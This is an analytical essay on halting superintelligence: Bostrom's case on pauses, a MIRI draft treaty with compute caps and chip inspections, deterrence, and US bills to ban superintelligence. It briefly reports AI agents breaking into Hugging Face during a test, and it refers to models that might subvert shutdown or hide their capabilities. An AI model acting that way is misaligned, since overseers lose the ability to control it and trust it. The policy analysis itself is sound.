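Even when future generations are counted, a permanent halt might qualify as an existential catastrophe, because *Astronomical Waste* includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. But a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible, and a later generation could lift it after a century. A delay of a hundred years would be nearly as bad as a permanent one for people alive now, but it would hardly matter for humanity as a whole.

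Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to secret military projects or to less scrupulous countries, or enforcement might require a state with totalitarian powers. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead when the pause ended, leaving people less time to adapt. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. They are objections to particular designs for a pause more than to waiting itself, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

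### Whether building early could benefit humanity

Bostrom's calculation shows that a gamble on superintelligence can be good for people on average even if nobody has shown that it is safe, just as a risky operation can be good for a patient. If the risk were 20%, safety research were making no progress and everyone would share in the longer lives it made possible, building superintelligence now would greatly raise the life expectancy of people alive today. Supporters of limits therefore go too far when they say, as they often do, that superintelligence would not benefit humanity until someone had shown it to be safe.

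The supporters have a better argument, that building early would benefit people less than waiting would. At a risk of 20%, this is true for existing people if safety improves by more than about 0.6 points a year and the wait eventually ends. It is true under much weaker conditions for anyone who also cares about future generations. In Bostrom's own models, at least a short pause is best in most cases where the risk is substantial and safety is improving at a reasonable rate.

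However, nobody knows the probability of catastrophe or how fast it is changing. The safety record of 2026 includes falling failure rates on particular tests, but neither number can be calculated from it, so a government can't read the right launch date from a table. It can still make waiting a better choice by funding safety research and work on ageing, and by giving any limit a review date and published criteria for lifting it.

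## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and whether it could be enforced

Bostrom worried that a pause might push development into secret military projects, or need a state with totalitarian powers to enforce it. How likely that is depends on what inspectors would have to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer so far. It contains a draft treaty, written article by article, to put the 2025 statement's prohibition into practice. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They think the halt might have to last decades, and they concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to sign the treaty.

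### Limits on training, chips and outsiders

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and adjust the details. Other countries could join, but only the Council could amend the treaty.

The main rules depend on how much computation a training run uses:

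| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Developers could keep running the models they already have, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medicine.

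These limits are very low. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues set low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they describe all their thresholds as guesses.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is narrower than the usual definition. Inspectors would rarely have to apply this definition, because the treaty presumes that any unauthorised work beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This avoids the problem Dean Ball raised about defining what a ban covers, but it also treats a lot of harmless work as a violation.

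The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent capacity in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners of larger clusters would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. Given credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, members would normally try sanctions first, and could then resort to cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it could still become a target afterwards.

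### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would first look for existing chips. Owners would have to report theirs, and inspectors would check the reports against manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with 10,000 of them uses as much power as a town. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites down to around that size, or about 10 megawatts. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts and could go unnoticed in an ordinary office.

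Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, but it was looking only for large sites, and governments could find many more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

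New chips are easier to track. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and three firms make the special memory those processors need. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories produce all the main processors. Inspectors would track every chip from the factory to a monitored site, and production would stop wherever they could not do so. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, but it is probably still feasible.

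Once the chips are in known buildings, inspectors have to tell permitted uses from training. They could use cameras and measure power and network traffic. They could also ask operators to declare what they ran, then rerun a sample elsewhere to see whether the results match. Slow connections between chips would make large training runs very inefficient, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates. Inference, which means running a finished model, would still work because it needs little communication between chips. Chips that could report reliably on their own use are probably two to five years of research away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and any chips they could not verify would stay switched off.

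Inspectors would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in some companies. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

If inspectors suspected a hidden site, a member could ask for a challenge inspection at 24 hours' notice. But the Executive Council has to approve each one unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, gives a country no right to refuse. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities such as military data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a project. Both concessions would make the treaty easier to sign, but the two leading countries would have to rely mostly on their own spies to watch each other, which the draft explicitly provides for.

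### Sixteen chips and four years

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make the training limit hard to break in secret. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit format, and a well-run training job gets about half of that, or 5 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen of them therefore do 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. To reach the two thresholds they need

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about two weeks, and

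10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

Scher and colleagues assume a less precise 8-bit format that is twice as fast, so their figures are 7.3 days and two years. Either way, someone with an unregistered cluster could easily reach the size that needs approval, but would need years to reach the prohibited size.

Larger clusters are easier to find but need much less time:

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find, according to the draft |
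|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 8 months | Hard |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Very hard |

Clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand chips are the most worrying, because they might escape notice and could finish a prohibited run in weeks or months. Even the lower estimate of smuggled chips would be enough to fill a hundred clusters of a thousand chips each. The draft requires members to register every cluster of more than 16 chips within 120 days, but its timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters.

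A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not produce superintelligence with today's methods, since dozens of existing models used more. So a few undetected clusters would not defeat the treaty at first. But they would become more dangerous over time, because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year.

### How a cap on computation weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. A widely used estimate is that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

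At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 81 times less in four years, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could then train it in 18 days instead of four years. Their owner could keep the same chips without breaking any rule on how many are allowed, but the cap would no longer do what its drafters intended.

The rate is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though it describes the method as quite unreliable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that better post-training adds another factor of three a year, for a total of about nine. These figures also predate most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor of two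 to three, as Cotra estimates, threefold a year becomes ninefold to 27-fold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A common estimate is that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over a decade, but for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain may have been only about 20-fold. A violator with few chips might therefore gain less from new methods than a big company would. This is only mildly good news for caps, because the treaty's lower threshold is a million times larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP.

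Inference also weakens a cap on training, because the draft doesn't count the computation a finished model uses to work through hard problems. The draft accepts that gap on the view that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. It warns that if models could, governments would have to control inference too, which would take more invasive measures. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models now can, so the simpler treaty that monitors only training may already be out of date.

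Developers can also spread training across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between one developer coordinating distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and many contributors pooling their chips without central coordination. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from MIRI itself, concludes that training spread over small sites could exceed the draft's cap. It recommends a limit on chip memory, a chip registry and whistleblower programmes.

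*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who regards AI computation as just distributed computing and thinks nobody could govern it without controlling all distributed computing. Mueller's view goes too far for now, because most AI still depends on specialised chips from a few factories, wherever those chips are later installed. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect the tracking of new chips and the monitoring of known sites to keep working as the amount of computation needed falls, and the search for hidden chips to fail first. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and all legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles.

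### Why the draft restricts research as well

A cap on computation limits only one source of progress, so the draft also prohibits much of the research that makes AI more efficient. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. If methods kept improving threefold every year, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher's team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips.

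The ban covers work on better training methods for general AI, ways of training outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. It also covers funding, teaching or publishing such work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. It would be hard to tell which research met that condition. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a way to translate languages, and an official at the time might well have approved it as a harmless application.

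In the United States, a ban on publishing would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing such information but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

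Enforcement is harder still. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale, which would make it easier to detect.

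Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. Governments could have AI screen a company's code for prohibited methods, or pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. They would not have to watch everyone who can program, because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. One industry executive thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to lead development of a frontier model.

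The ban might do a lot of good even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. At a threefold reduction each year, the computation needed for a given model falls a hundredfold in about four years. If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10% would stretch that to about 42 years. This calculation is very rough, and it assumes that the researchers are people who risk prosecution. The threat of prison wouldn't deter an AI agent, and a government running a secret project would not prosecute its own staff.

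In the talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. That seems right, because inspectors can count chips but would mostly depend on what people tell them about research.

### Nuclear safeguards and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 allows most of its members to use nuclear power but not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance at more than 700 declared sites, using inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. It also receives intelligence from governments, which helped it discover undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. Even so, North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

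The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's official documents, secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

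The usual lesson from the Biological Weapons Convention is that a treaty needs inspectors, and the draft provides for plenty. But the draft restricts both data centres and research on algorithms, which resemble different precedents. A data centre is like a uranium enrichment plant, since it is large and expensive, uses a lot of electricity and is full of equipment that few companies can make. Research on algorithms is more like biology, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and the same work has peaceful uses. Inspectors might not have found the Soviet weapons laboratories even if the convention had provided for them.

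The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, a project with 10 people would have about a 10% chance of exposure each year, and one with 100 people would have a 63% chance. At that rate, a programme with tens of thousands of staff should have been exposed almost at once, yet the Soviet one stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. People in a closed state are evidently much less likely to talk. Offers of asylum might help a little, but only people who can leave the country could use them.

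AI differs from both precedents in ways that mostly make a treaty harder to enforce. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Companies rather than governments do most of the work on AI, and they expect to make a great deal of money from it. In the talk, Scher compared the $10 billion market for ozone-destroying chemicals when governments restricted them with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. A year's sales and a company's total value are not really comparable, but the difference in scale is real. Nuclear controls can also be worth having even if they occasionally fail. Four countries acquired the bomb outside the treaty, and most people would still say that it has worked fairly well. If the danger is as great as the draft treaty claims, a treaty on superintelligence would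 have to prevent every such failure.

Aguirre argues that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would not give its owner power over others. A government that agreed with him would have no reason to cheat on the treaty.

### The race with China

Many American critics assume China would sign the treaty and break it, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect the same of the United States. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up America's lead. They reject a pause by one country because they think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between only the American and Chinese governments would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up.

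The deal's chances of holding depend mainly on whether each side's leaders think anyone could control a superintelligence. Leaders who think nobody could will want both countries to stop, and their main fear will be that the other side doesn't understand the danger. Moderately good inspections could be enough to reassure them. But leaders who think their own country probably could control one would most want to continue in secret while the other side stops. The draft's inspections don't look strong enough to prevent that, especially when either government can veto an inspection of its own sites. The treaty can therefore work only if leaders already accept much of Aguirre's argument that superintelligence would absorb power from whoever built it.

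The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties despite deep distrust, because both feared nuclear war. But both governments had seen what nuclear weapons could do, which is not yet true of superintelligence.

Delay also makes cheating more attractive. A government that expects inspectors in a year can set some chips aside now, and Scher worried in the talk that both countries would do this and then start small secret projects. Such a project would have fewer chips and people than today's companies, so it would progress more slowly, but it might eventually get ahead if everyone else had stopped. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

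Military force is not a realistic way to enforce the treaty against the two leading powers, the United States and China, because a strike on either country's data centres could start a nuclear war. Force is a more realistic threat against weaker countries, which makes the treaty look rather unfair. The draft describes pre-emptive strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to a country that has suffered an armed attack, and many lawyers would not accept that a training run counts as one.

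### Surveillance and the power of two governments

To enforce the treaty, governments would track chips, interview scientists and monitor where they work. Scher also considers putting monitoring software on researchers' computers, running sting operations and using lie detectors, although scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening people. A government could misuse any of these powers to intimidate its critics.

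Scher and colleagues concede this but think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Monitoring a few thousand researchers seems a minor harm by comparison, but the comparison leaves out other options. A treaty that covered only large data centres, for instance, would require much less surveillance of individuals, though it would do less to stop progress.

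The amount of surveillance would also depend on how well the research ban worked. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can leave ordinary people alone. If training methods kept getting more efficient in secret, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and the pressure to watch private computers would grow. The fear of an intrusive state is therefore more justified for a treaty that lasts decades than for one that lasts five years.

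Nobody may build superintelligence during the halt, so the draft avoids the official monopoly that Dean Ball feared for that period. But one of its possible conditions for ending the halt is the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project", which would be very close to such a monopoly. The other conditions include a good record in alignment research over several years and an established consensus that the methods work. The draft does not list public approval, which was the second condition in the 2025 statement. Two governments, only one of which faces competitive elections, would decide when to lift the ban for everyone.

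### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can restrain each other without an agreement, through what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence would have to expect them to sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and eventually, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The paper argues that the major powers are already in this position.

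Deterrence has a great advantage over a treaty because no state has to sign an agreement or admit inspectors. It also works between governments that disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled, because a state can fear a rival's success in controlling it as much as an accident.

Deterrence by sabotage still depends on detection. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after a visible attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a state needs to know how close the rival is. At the speeds in the table, 100,000 H100s would take nearly eight months to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which might be long enough to notice and respond. A million would take 23 days. If progress came instead from thousands of AI agents doing research on chips that also serve ordinary customers, there might be no single run to attack and no obvious moment to act.

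The other danger is misjudgement. Without agreed limits, each state decides for itself what counts as a bid for dominance, and might bomb a data centre that was only being used for ordinary work. A treaty can reduce this risk by stating what is prohibited and giving both sides information about any prohibited activity.

The two approaches also overlap, because the draft includes a good deal of deterrence. It would keep chips in a limited number of known buildings, partly so that other countries could disable them if a member broke out of the treaty. The draft acknowledges that existing chips would let a country break out quickly. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild, giving the others far longer to react. The draft rejects this option because people would lose the AI services they already use.

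### What could start before a treaty

Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full agreement in stages. The United States and China might start by setting up emergency hotlines and exchanging information about their large data centres. Later they could notify each other before big training runs and test inspection methods together, still without either side having to stop any of its AI work.

The United States already uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips, and it needs to know whether buyers keep the chips where they said they would. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using checks on exported chips to try out methods that a later treaty would need. It rates physical inspection as established but invasive, and suggests newer methods such as asking a buyer at short notice to send a chip back.

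Governments have previously limited a first treaty to what they could verify. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they could not reliably detect them. A first treaty on AI could likewise prohibit very large training runs in big data centres, which states can already find, and leave research for later. Such a treaty would be far easier to enforce than the MIRI draft, and easier for both governments to accept, but it would quickly become less effective. If the computation needed for a given model fell threefold a year, a cap set a hundred times below the dangerous level would protect people for about four years, or only two if it fell tenfold a year.

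## The bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

A national ban is easier to start than a treaty because a single legislature can pass it without China's agreement. Legislators in Washington and London each introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects both bills with a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The bills' drafters have to settle whether an engineer who trains a particular model is committing a crime, a question the signatories of the 2025 statement could leave open.

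### What Sanders and Casar propose

The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, or S. 5493. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

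The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would have a board of expert advisers and would monitor frontier systems at every stage. Its officials would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

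The pause would end much more easily than the ban on superintelligence. The 2025 statement requires broad scientific consensus and public support before development goes ahead, but the pause requires only a working regulator with rules in place. A president who disliked the law could appoint a like-minded secretary, who could write weak rules within months. This is a real possibility, since Donald Trump has resisted recent calls for more oversight of AI. The ban avoids this weakness because it has no conditions for lifting it, but that also makes it stricter than the 2025 statement.

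The sponsors say they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites 2025 statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would stop development if they could not operate safely, and a similar commitment by Anthropic in 2023. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, which supports the sponsors' view that voluntary commitments don't last. All these promises applied only if safeguards were missing, so they are a good argument for the pause but a poor one for a ban that would continue even if the safeguards worked.

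Other members of Congress prefer a much milder approach. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that the act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

### How the definition changed

The sponsors described superintelligence in several ways within three weeks:

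| Where | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Announcement, 3 September | Systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow human governments |
| Sanders's post on X, 3 September | A mind "smarter than any human" that can operate independently beyond human control |
| One-page summary, 3 September | Systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity |
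| The bill as the Associated Press described it, 23 September | Systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The summary's wording is by far the broadest, since it covers AGI as well as superintelligence. It also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a developer could not avoid the ban by selling a model without the tools that make it an agent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and Walker reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, the summary's wording covers a model that had just gone on sale.

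*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, omits the word "match" from its account of the bill, which narrows the definition considerably. "Human cognitive ability" could still mean the ability of an average adult, a leading expert or everybody together, and those levels are years of AI progress apart.

The second half of the definition covers what a system could do to people, regardless of its scores on ability tests. It resembles the definition in the MIRI draft treaty but adds disempowerment, which the summary illustrates with overthrowing or "undermining" the US government. The meaning of overthrowing is fairly clear, but a prosecutor could argue that a good propaganda system undermines a government. Testing for the ability is also awkward, because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government,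 and a capable system might hide what it can do.

The narrower definition did not make the whole bill narrower, because the text also bans systems well short of superintelligence.

### The six precursor traits

In November, Del Schlangen examined this part of the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The announcement had also promised to ban systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

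Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one of these traits, including for use inside a company. The rule on internal use is sensible, because a developer can use a model to speed up its research long before selling it, and a model can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bans on possession and funding apply much more widely. A hospital that had downloaded a capable programming model would possess it, and an investor in the company that made it might be funding it.

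In the summary, officials were to find dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Under the rule Schlangen describes, having such a capability is already a violation. The two approaches could be compatible if the department gave developers time to remove a capability before anyone prosecuted them. Removal might be feasible for hacking, which companies already try to block. It would be much harder for AI research, which consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments. A model without those skills would be of little use to other programmers and scientists.

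The phrase "could lead to" also makes it harder for developers to know what to test for if a court treats the six traits as examples rather than a complete list. Better memory or better mathematics might then count too, because either could lead to superintelligence.

### Whether today's models would be illegal

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but it probably falls outside the definition of superintelligence. It fails at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and METR thought that Anthropic's July models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Claude may, however, have the first precursor trait.

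Whether Claude would be illegal depends partly on what it means to "automate" research. If automating any part of the process is enough, Claude would be illegal, but so would a lot of older software, such as programs that try thousands of settings for a neural network and keep the best. If the word means automating the whole process, Claude would be legal, because people still choose the problems and judge the results.

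Prosecutors could then turn to the phrase "greatly accelerate". METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would be below 1.5. AI would be raising the pace by more than a third, and by even more if it was already helping in the earlier period. A doubling would probably count as "greatly", though an increase of a third might not.

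Schlangen thinks the verb settles the matter. In the bill's press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. By that description, leading models have at least two of the forbidden traits. A judge would start from the text of the bill, not the press release. But when the text is ambiguous, what the sponsors thought it meant can carry some weight, and here it supports conviction.

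Schlangen appears to be right that the bill would outlaw leading models, but the sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. Casar said in the announcement that AI models are already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. On that view, a law that spared the models of 2026 would have failed. However, the sponsors present the bill as a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced development, which most people would take to mean that they could keep the AI they already use.

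Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. The same reasoning would rule out bans on homemade bombs, which governments forbid even if the bombs have never hurt anyone. The bill's sponsors compare its prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike bomb makers, AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

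### Prison for recklessness

Because of this uncertainty, it matters what state of mind the crime requires. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so an honest mistake or a careless failure to notice the risk is not enough.

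Suppose an engineer is training a successor to a model that already speeds up research. She doesn't want to build anything illegal, but her company forecasts a 30% chance that the new model will greatly accelerate AI development. If she continues, a prosecutor could say that she knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. Almost everyone who works on frontier training could be in her position, since better performance at programming is one of their employers' goals. Her best defence would be that the risk was justified, and a jury would have to decide that without any agreed standard.

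A law that punished only intentional violations would have the opposite fault, because developers could say, often truthfully, that they had only wanted a better assistant. The people most likely to build a dangerous system by accident would then face no criminal penalty. Recklessness is therefore a defensible standard for the ban on superintelligence, where an error could kill everyone, but it is much harder to defend for a trait that products already on the market may have.

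The wording might also fail in court. American judges can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and defendants could challenge both "greatly accelerate" and "could lead to" on that ground. Congress could reduce the problem by specifying a test and a maximum score, though developers would then have a reason to keep their systems just below it.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

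In November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI alone would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. The ban he described would last "until we have better control on the situation", so it is conditional, like the prohibition in the 2025 statement and unlike his own bill.

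When asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the larger bill. But Schlangen points out that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The closest it comes to a definition is the first precursor trait, so a skinny bill that copied that trait would still outlaw models that millions of people use for other purposes.

Congress could instead ban an activity, such as an AI developer letting a model design and train its successor. Most users would be unaffected, and a bank could still use the same model for programming. Inspectors would have to watch only a few large companies. They would need to see how those companies used AI internally, which is intrusive but takes far less work than searching for hidden chips.

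The drafters would still have to decide how much human involvement makes research legal. If the ban applied only when AI worked with no human input, a company could comply by having an employee approve each new design, perhaps after a few minutes' reading. Aguirre's commander who keeps clicking "yes" would satisfy such a law. If any substantial help from AI broke the law, Anthropic would have to return to writing most of its code by hand. A rule between the two might let AI write code and run experiments that people had chosen, but forbid it to choose the experiments or start a large training run. Companies and inspectors would argue about borderline cases, but at least the arguments would be about records of what happened rather than what a model might be capable of.

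A ban of this kind could also slow safety research. The Claude agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one were doing AI research, and their result might help developers build more capable models as well as safer ones. An exemption for safety work would be reasonable, though developers would be tempted to describe much of their work as safety work.

Even a well-drafted ban on recursive self-improvement would deal with only part of the danger. It would slow the fastest route to superintelligence, but human researchers could still build it. The ban also wouldn't help workers whom existing AI can replace. To address that concern, Sanders introduced a separate bill in June for a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

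### Support and opposition in the United States

Cappelletti quotes two people who build AI and support the Sanders and Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course. Their views deserve attention because they are informed and speak against their employers' commercial interests, but the support of a few people doesn't show what most of their colleagues think. Scholz also called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of endorsing the bill's permanent prohibition.

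Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, agrees with parts of the bill. He favours an agency and is open to a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone.

There is a good case for separating these elements. Congress can repeal a permanent ban, but repeal normally requires both houses and the president, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. A determined minority could therefore keep the ban in force even if scientists solved alignment in 2040. With an expiry date, supporters would have to win a new vote to continue the ban, and they might lose for reasons unrelated to safety. Written conditions for lifting the ban, with a scheduled review, would partly avoid both problems.

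The objection that the United States would be acting alone is weaker against a pause than against a permanent ban. The MIRI team thought a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped, so a short pause would give up some of the American lead and a permanent ban would give up all of it. The sponsors' bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the American ban would not wait for those agreements. Supporters can fairly reply that Washington will find it hard to ask China to stop while American companies carry on, but China might still not follow.

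Other critics reject bans altogether. Nine months before the bill, Castro (2025) argued in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that such proposals rest on speculation and would hold back science and weaken national security. Castro prefers monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. Castro's claim that today's systems are tools and not autonomous threats is harder to defend after the incidents of July. Audits are still useful, and the bill's federal approval system would need them. But monitoring incidents does not address Tegmark's point that the first mistake could be final.

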